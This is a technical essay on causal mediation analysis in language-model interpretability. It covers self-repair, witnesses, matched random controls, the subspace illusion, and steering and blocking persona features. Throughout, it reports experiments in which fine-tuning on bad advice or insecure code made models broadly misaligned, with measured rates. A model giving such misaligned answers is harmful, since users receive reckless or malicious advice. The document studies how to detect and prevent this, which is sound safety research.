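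Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such cases expose a weakness in the usual test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the test (overdetermination). In a second case, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown (preemption).

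Mueller expects ablation to find the main cause in cases of preemption, where a backup would take over if the main cause were removed, and to miss only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would certainly have broken otherwise, taking away Suzy's rock makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. Likewise, ablating a main component with a perfect backup would appear to have no effect.

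Causation also isn't always transitive. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, showing that latent A changes latent B, and that B changes the behaviour, doesn't establish that A is a mediator, so A's effect on the behaviour has to be measured separately.

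Mueller recommends injecting a component's activation where it is absent, as well as removing it where it is present. This works for both invented pairs, since each latent has a large effect in one of the two models. It fails if two redundant latents both depend on a third. Removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, and injecting either one changes nothing because the third is missing. Only a test that removes both together would find them, so Mueller also suggests searching over sets of components, with a greedy search as a compromise to reduce compute.

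How often this happens is less certain. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one behaviour usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Researchers had already found preemption in the GPT-2 circuit, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measures how much it distorts the scores there. With the outcome defined as the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, the name mover with the largest pure indirect effect of any head (2.58) had a total indirect effect of only 0.29.

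Removing more of the model can even do less damage. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with those from a prompt about different names lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the difference by 1.44. Once the circuit heads had been replaced, however, replacing the other 118 as well raised it by 1.08, because without the circuit those heads favour the wrong name.

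A pure indirect effect larger than the total one identifies a backup in the redundant pair, but in general it is only a hint. Four of the backup heads behave like name movers and show this pattern, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup head barely shows the pattern, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this kind of test to search for backups. It removes a main set of components and ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects grow. It recovered the known backups in GPT-2.

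### Holding the backups still

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose *Slaying the Hydra* appeared in October 2026, use a different remedy for self-repair. They borrow the idea of a witness from the philosophy of causation. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw, and her throw counts as a cause again. In a network, a witness is a component downstream of the one under test that the researcher pins to its original value so that it can't compensate. The procedure is as follows:

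1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every component's activation.
2. Choose a set of mediators $M$ to test, and a set of witnesses $W$ among the components downstream of them.
3. Run the same prompt again, give the mediators their values from an alternative prompt, and pin the witnesses to the values recorded in step 1.
4. Let all other components recompute as usual, and subtract the outcome from that of the original run.
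5. Repeat with other sets of mediators and witnesses and average the results, since nobody knows in advance which components are the backups.

With $a$ for the original prompt and $a'$ for the alternative, one repetition measures

$$Y\big(a, M(a), W(a)\big) - Y\big(a, M(a'), W(a)\big)$$

In the GPT-2 task, the witnesses reverse the ranking:

| | Scored alone | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
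| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The name movers look almost irrelevant when scored alone, because the backups compensate for their removal. They have about twice the backups' effect when the backups are held fixed in some of the runs.

Pinning works against a backup that becomes more active when the main component is removed, but not against one that was already active. In the redundant pair, B already has its high fine-tuned value, so pinning it there would leave the misalignment rate at 39%. Pinning B can also block a real effect that the researcher wants to measure, because A may influence the answer through B.

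This second problem may be one reason for the mixed results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built the idea into a search method, JuntaLearner, which patches large sets of heads at once and gradually narrows them down. Pinning all the eligible witnesses worsened the circuits in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on all three measures. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures.

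Starting with large sets helped more consistently, improving the search in all three models compared with training on single heads. Even so, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model was barely better than exact scoring of one head at a time, averaging 0.65 against 0.64 on a scale where 1 means that removing even very small circuits destroys the behaviour. Its main advantage on Llama was speed. On the slowest task, training took at most 16 minutes, while exact scoring took 97. Scoring components one at a time is therefore a reasonable way to rank them, even when the scores poorly describe how the components work together.

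### Measure the set first

For a set of selected latents, this suggests the following order of work:

1. Swap the whole set at once, in both directions. The results are the set's pure and total indirect effects, and everything later only divides them up.
2. Swap each latent alone, then swap the whole set except that latent. A latent with a small effect alone whose omission greatly reduces the joint effect has a backup within the set. A latent with a large effect alone that the set can spare shares its effect with another member.
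3. With the set swapped, test the strongest candidates outside it again. Any whose effects have grown may be backups, and belong in the set.
4. Report the joint effect first, then each latent's contribution together with the order in which it entered.

For ten latents, the first two steps take 21 swaps in each direction, while testing every subset would take 1,023. These two steps can still miss more complicated arrangements, such as three latents that back one another up, so some random subsets are worth testing too.

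The order of entry matters because it can determine the whole contribution. In the fine-tuned model, the two pairs give:

| | Redundant pair | Pair that acts only together |
|---|---|---|
| Latent that enters first | 1 point | 30 points |
| Latent that enters second | 29 points | 0 points |
| Average over both orders | 15 points | 15 points |

Averaging over orders is a common way to get one number per component, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* proposes such an average for path-specific effects. Here the average is the same for two opposite mechanisms. The paper advises also reporting how much the individual values vary, which would at least warn the reader.

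### From prompts to fine-tuning

The experiments on self-repair, witnesses and set search all compare prompts within one model, mostly with attention heads as the components. These methods have not yet been shown to work when the treatment is fine-tuning and the components are latents. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies interventional effects to neural networks, but its tasks are flying aircraft, driving and classifying birds.

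Interactions between latents may be weaker after a light fine-tune. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is limited by how far each of them moves and by how sharply the later layers curve. When two prompts differed by one word, the pure and total indirect effects ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). With very different prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger version of GPT-2. A base model and its fine-tuned version read the same text and often have similar activations.

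That proof assumes the later layers are the same in every run. Fine-tuning changes those layers, so the mediated interaction between fine-tuning and a single feature can be large even if the activations barely change. The limit still applies to two latents at one layer that a researcher swaps within the fine-tuned model, because the weights are the same in every run.

Witnesses, the latents held fixed during a test, need more care when studying fine-tuning than when studying prompts. Holding downstream latents at their fine-tuned values preserves part of what fine-tuning did, and some of them may carry the effect of the latent being tested. It would help to watch how they respond when the tested latent returns to its base value. Latents that pass the effect along should move towards their own base values, while those that compensate should move further from theirs.

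Prakash and colleagues' two groups of attention heads had overlapping effects, so they would be a good place to look for self-repair after fine-tuning. A researcher would have to replace the groups' values in the fine-tuned model with those from the base model, first for each group separately and then for both at once, because swapping fine-tuned values into the base model can't show self-repair after removal.

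## Checking that the selected features carry the effect

When a set of latents has a joint indirect effect of 30 points, part of that effect may come from the way the researcher found the set. Editing the latents may lower misalignment only on the prompts used to choose them, or any edit of the same size might lower it as much. The five checks below address the main alternative explanations and are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

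| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Measure again on new prompts | The effect came from picking the luckiest candidates |
| Repeat with matched random features | Any edit of this kind would do the same |
| Steer up in the base model and down in the fine-tuned one | The feature has no influence on the behaviour |
| Measure coherence and other abilities | The edit damaged the model |
| Fine-tune again and test the same features | The result belongs to one training run |

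### New prompts

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the measured effects of those chosen. If 1,000 latents have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the largest estimate will be about 10 points on average. If that latent is measured again on new prompts, its estimate will average zero.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu guarded against this by using one set of 44 prompts to choose 20 latents and a separate set for all their main results. As expected, blocking the latents worked better on the prompts used for selection. The new prompts should also contain different questions, since a rephrased question about making quick money shares most of the quirks of the original.

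### Matched random features

A random control repeats the intervention with randomly chosen features. It should match the original intervention in number of features, layer, operation and size of edit. In an activation space with 5,120 dimensions, a random eight-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.16% of a vector's squared length. A subspace that the model uses heavily contains much more, so removing it disturbs the model more, whatever it represents. Nadaf matched a random subspace to a persona subspace by number of dimensions, layers and operation, but did not run a control matched for how much of the activation the two subspaces carried.

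One random set is also too few. If the selected features are no better than random ones, they have a one in two chance of beating a single random set. They have a one in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random sets, so 19 is the minimum for significance at the 5% level.

Selected features can have only slightly more effect than random ones, as an audit of autoencoder latents shows. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for autoencoder latents behind the wrong answers that two small Gemma 3 models gave to multiple-choice questions. They started with 81,304 candidates and kept those that predicted errors in at least two datasets without mainly tracking the prompt's format or the letter of the answer. A further filter, based on how each latent's direction relates to the answer, left 55. They then edited one latent at a time on test questions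 and measured the change in the logit margin, the correct answer's logit minus that of the strongest wrong answer.

| | Selected latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin, editing the question or options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected, editing the question or options | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Average size of the change in margin, editing the final token | 0.154 | 0.237 |

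On the words of the question and options, random latents moved the margin 78% as far as the selected ones. The difference of 0.041 is probably real, since its interval (0.014 to 0.067) excludes zero. After adjusting for the size of the edit and its context, the difference remained clear only for the answer options. At the final token, the random latents had a larger effect than the selected ones.

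Intervening on the selected latents also did not consistently improve or worsen the answers. In 41,280 interventions on questions and options, 35 wrong answers became correct and 36 correct answers became wrong. Without the random control, an average change of 0.187 after such elaborate filtering could easily have been mistaken for evidence of an error mechanism.

The audit edited single latents within one model, so a set of latents that fine-tuning changed could beat its random control by more. Replacing five attention heads in misaligned Qwen models comfortably beat the random control. But a large effect is not enough. In the audit, latents chosen by an existing method, HalluSAE, changed the final-token margin by 1.76 on average, 11 times as much as the selected latents, without correcting detectably more errors. Their median activation frequency was 0.58, compared with about 0.0013 for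 the selected and random latents. A fair random control for such latents would need latents that are active equally often.

### Steering in both directions

Steering the base model upwards tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour, and steering the fine-tuned model downwards tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give very different results. Nadaf added the persona subspace to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never been fine-tuned to give bad advice. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for a fine-tuned model. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. Removing the subspace from a fine-tuned model as it generated its answers reduced its misalignment by 36.0% (interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while removing a random subspace did not reduce it.

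The pure indirect effect is the rate of the behaviour when steering shifts activations along the subspace by the same amount as fine-tuning did, not the highest rate that steering can reach. Steering strengths are therefore easiest to interpret as multiples of this shift. Removal has a similar problem because it sets the feature to zero, whereas the controlled direct effect is based on setting it to its value in the base model.

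Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran both tests on Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. Adding a persona direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction had no effect, and neither did removing a persona direction taken from models trained on insecure code. The insecure-code control is stricter than the random one because it shows that the reduction depends on removing the model's own persona direction, not just any direction linked to misalignment.

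### Coherence and lost abilities

An edit can lower the misalignment rate just by making answers incoherent, because nonsense doesn't count as misaligned. If an edit made half of all answers incoherent at random, a misalignment rate of 40% over all answers would fall to 20%, even though the coherent answers were no better. Nadaf saw this at doses beyond the main range. The overall rate fell because most answers were incoherent, but 87% of those still coherent at the next dose up were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment to 3.1% by removing the persona direction at every layer instead of a few, but this also reduced coherence. Reporting the misalignment rate both over all answers and over coherent answers helps readers spot such cases.

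Checking coherence is not enough, because a model can write fluently and still have lost abilities. Three abilities are worth testing: the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, performance on unrelated tasks, and the ability to portray a bad character when a user asks for one. If the last of these disappears, the edit may have lowered misalignment by removing the model's ability to represent villains at all, which would be a different finding.

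### A second fine-tuning run

To test whether a feature's role depends on the random seed, one can fine-tune again with a new seed and measure the same latents, rather than search again, because a new search would almost always find something. Drake and Eberstadt re-estimated their persona direction for insecure code from several training runs. The cosine similarity between runs was 0.75 to 0.84, so the direction is fairly stable. One of four runs produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction for the transplant test.

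Repeating the check with different data or a different training method tests whether the finding generalises. After a correction for the uneven spread of activations, the code direction had a similarity of only 0.18 to 0.30 with the direction for bad medical advice. The training method mattered even more when Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter chat model on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, activations moved towards the persona direction and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. With full fine-tuning, activations moved away from it and 0.3% were misaligned. So even if a persona feature mediates the effect of LoRA training on this model, full fine-tuning produces almost no misalignment for it to mediate.

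### Control without mediation

A feature can pass all the steering tests and mediate nothing. Suppose that the log-odds of a misaligned answer are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4 + M + 4T$$

and that fine-tuning leaves the feature $M$ at zero. The base model then gives 1.8% misaligned answers and the fine-tuned model 50%. Steering the base model by +4 raises its rate to 50%, and steering the fine-tuned model by −4 lowers its rate to 1.8%. The feature can reproduce the whole effect and can remove the whole effect, but fine-tuning worked by another route. Swapping the feature's values between the models would reveal this at once, since the values are the same and the swap changes nothing.

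In research on toxic language, the presumed mediators carried only part of the effect of fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO reduces toxicity by dampening a few "toxic" neurons, whose outputs push the model towards swear words and slurs. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this by patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each of four pretrained models, they selected the 256 MLP neurons whose output directions were most similar to a toxicity direction. They then set these neurons to their average activations after DPO and measured the toxicity of the model's text.

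| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share reproduced by toxic neurons | Share reproduced by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 50% |

The last column shows the results of subtracting the toxicity direction from the final layer's activations. Steering can reproduce at least half of DPO's effect, but the neurons most aligned with the direction account for 2.5% to 24% of it. A researcher who used only steering might have credited those neurons with most of the change.

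The rest of the effect comes from small shifts spread over very many neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons moved the activations away from toxicity, and the others moved them towards it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved them away into four groups, by whether a neuron's output direction points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% to 121% of the reduction in toxicity. The share can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that moved the activations towards toxicity.

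The patches went into the original model, so these shares resemble proportions based on the pure indirect effect, except that the patches used average activations instead of each prompt's own. Restoring the toxic neurons' original activations in the DPO model would measure the total indirect effect, which could be larger. In Llama or Gemma, it would have to be many times larger for the original explanation to hold.

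### The subspace illusion

Swapping a feature's values is better evidence than steering, but it can also mislead, especially if the researcher found the direction by searching for a swap that works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and adds them up with different weights:

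$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value changes with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries information from input to output.

We now run the network on 1 and on 5, and copy the activation along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from the second run into the first. The two runs differ by $(4,0,4)$, so the swap adds $(2,2,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$, giving $(3,2,1)$ and an output of $2\times2+1=5$. The output changes as if the direction carried the input, but only because the swap took part of the difference in the first value, which has no influence on the output, and added it to the second value, which normally never changes.

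The same thing can happen in real models. Makelov and colleagues returned to the task in which GPT-2 small has to end a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", and searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names. A score of 100% in the first column means the swap removed the model's average preference for the right name.

| What they swapped at layer 8 | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
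|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best single direction among the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best single direction in the layer's main activation vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later name mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The second row is suspicious because one direction has a large effect while the whole set of neurons that contains it has none. The third row shows that most of this effect depended on a difference that has no effect on the layer's output. The direction in the main activation vector still works after an equivalent test removes the part that the name mover heads (the heads that copy the right name to the output) cannot read. Makelov and colleagues consider that vector less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring because most autoencoders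 used for comparing models take it as input.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They apply the test to the third hidden value of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. After they remove the part that the output weights ignore, the swap changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this value as the carrier.

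That calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. It gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which is better than the result for the real one. Rescaling both to full length gives 5 for each. Either way, the test cannot tell the real direction from the misleading one in this network, because the output weights read only one direction. GPT-2's output weights read up to 768 directions, so the toy example's failure does not show that the test would fail there.

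Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the effect. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failed search rather than a convincing but false discovery. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half can matter even if it doesn't flip answers alone. In another experiment, on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly say that such a direction may not work for any other fact, which is another reason to test on new prompts.

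For fine-tuning, the dispute matters less than whether fine-tuning made the change that the swap makes. An autoencoder computes its latents with the encoder but converts them back into activations with the decoder, so a swap can detect one difference between the models and add a different one. Suppose a latent's decoder direction $d_k$ has length 1. If the latent rises by 4 but the two models' activations differ by only 0.2 along $d_k$, the swap adds a change that is mostly absent from the fine-tuned model. Comparing $d_k^\top(h_1-h_0)$ with the latent's rise on each prompt takes almost no compute. The two will not match exactly, because other latents' directions overlap with $d_k$, but a large gap is a warning that the swap may be adding a change fine-tuning did not make. Swapping the entire layer provides a second check, since a latent with a much larger effect than its whole layer needs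 an explanation.

### Blocking a feature during training

Blocking a feature during fine-tuning tests whether training would still produce the behaviour without it, whereas a swap measures how much of a finished model's behaviour passes through the feature. The blocked run ends with different weights, so its result is not an indirect effect of the original fine-tuning. If the behaviour still appears, the feature may have carried it in the original run, and the blocked run may have produced it through a different mechanism. If the behaviour does not appear, the block may have prevented the model from learning much at all.

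Nadaf's experiment prevented misalignment most completely. Nadaf found the persona subspace in the original model by having it read the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. When a random subspace was removed instead, the rate was 27.5%.

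The model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, and its score for giving such advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main outcome, so the two results are not independent. Giving reckless advice may be part of the persona. The experiment shows that misalignment did not form, but it does not show exactly what the block removed, because Nadaf did not test whether the blocked model could still play a bad character on request. In a related experiment that restricted weight changes instead, the model's measured ability to portray a bad character fell sharply.

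Removing the same subspace from the weight updates, instead of the activations, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights after training also failed. In the clearest attempt, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write into the activations. Adding the persona direction then brought misalignment back at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the subspace had re-formed. All three edits used much the same weight directions, so another choice might work better. Even so, finding a feature that carries a behaviour in the activations does not necessarily tell researchers which weights to edit.

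BLOCK-EM, the method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, uses a penalty instead of removal. For latents that misalignment raises, the addition to the training loss is

$$\lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\ z_k^{\text{current}} - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

so the penalty applies only when a latent exceeds its base value. Latents that misalignment lowers get the mirror image. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on bad financial advice, a moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21% with little incoherence. A much stronger one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. The latents found with financial advice also worked elsewhere. Averaged over six domains, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, added 2.7 percentage points of incoherence and reduced the trained behaviour by about 4%. Penalising random latents, or those that had merely shifted most, gave no reduction or only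 part of it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested where misalignment came from when it returned under longer training. It returned even when they froze every layer after the blocked one, so its return did not require changes to later layers. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with the base model's for each generated token eliminated the misalignment, so the behaviour still passed through that layer. A new search of that layer found further latents that could steer misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it consistently lower. The original latents were good mediators of a short fine-tune, but they did not include everything in the layer that could produce misalignment.

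Casademunt and colleagues had already published a method similar to Nadaf's, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. It removes chosen directions from the activations during training but not afterwards. The directions come from an autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

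Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general Qwen model, using one persona direction. After training on insecure code, misalignment was 1.6% when they removed that direction, 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and 4.75% when they removed nothing. Removing the persona direction left the rate of insecure code close to that of the random control (8.0% against 10.4%). This came from a single training run, but it suggests that blocking a direction can prevent broad misalignment without eliminating the model's ability to write insecure code.

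In their other experiment, they did the opposite, steering a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from the persona direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three training runs. Steering along random directions left it at 15.5% to 19.4%, no higher than without steering.

This probably happens because the weights learn to compensate for the steering. Suppose giving the bad advice requires 3 units of persona, and steering subtracts 4. The weights must then learn to produce 7, and all 7 remain when the steering stops. Completely removing a direction creates no pressure to compensate, because any persona the weights produce disappears before it can reduce the loss.

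Drake and Eberstadt argue instead that working against the persona helps when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when it is obvious. Nadaf's result is hard to reconcile with this, since complete removal prevented misalignment from openly bad advice. The difference between subtracting and removing seems a better explanation, though the two experiments also differed in model size and training method. Running both operations on the same model and data would settle the question.

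The backfire is good evidence that the persona takes part in the medical effect, because random directions did not produce it. When the same kind of feature was blocked, there was no misalignment in one training experiment, but misalignment doubled in another, so whether blocking works is not a reliable way to judge a mediator.

### What to report

A report of a mediating feature should state:

- the base model, the control, the training data and method, and the number of training runs
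- the outcome, the number of prompts, and whose text the models read
- how many candidates the search covered, and on which prompts
- the results for all four combinations of model and feature values, with intervals, on prompts that played no part in the search
- the same results for random features, with their number and what they match
- steering strengths as multiples of the change that fine-tuning made
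- misalignment over all answers and over coherent answers, and any abilities lost
- whether the same features carry the effect in a second training run
- the results of any block during training, kept apart from the indirect effects, with the length of training and whether the model still learned its task
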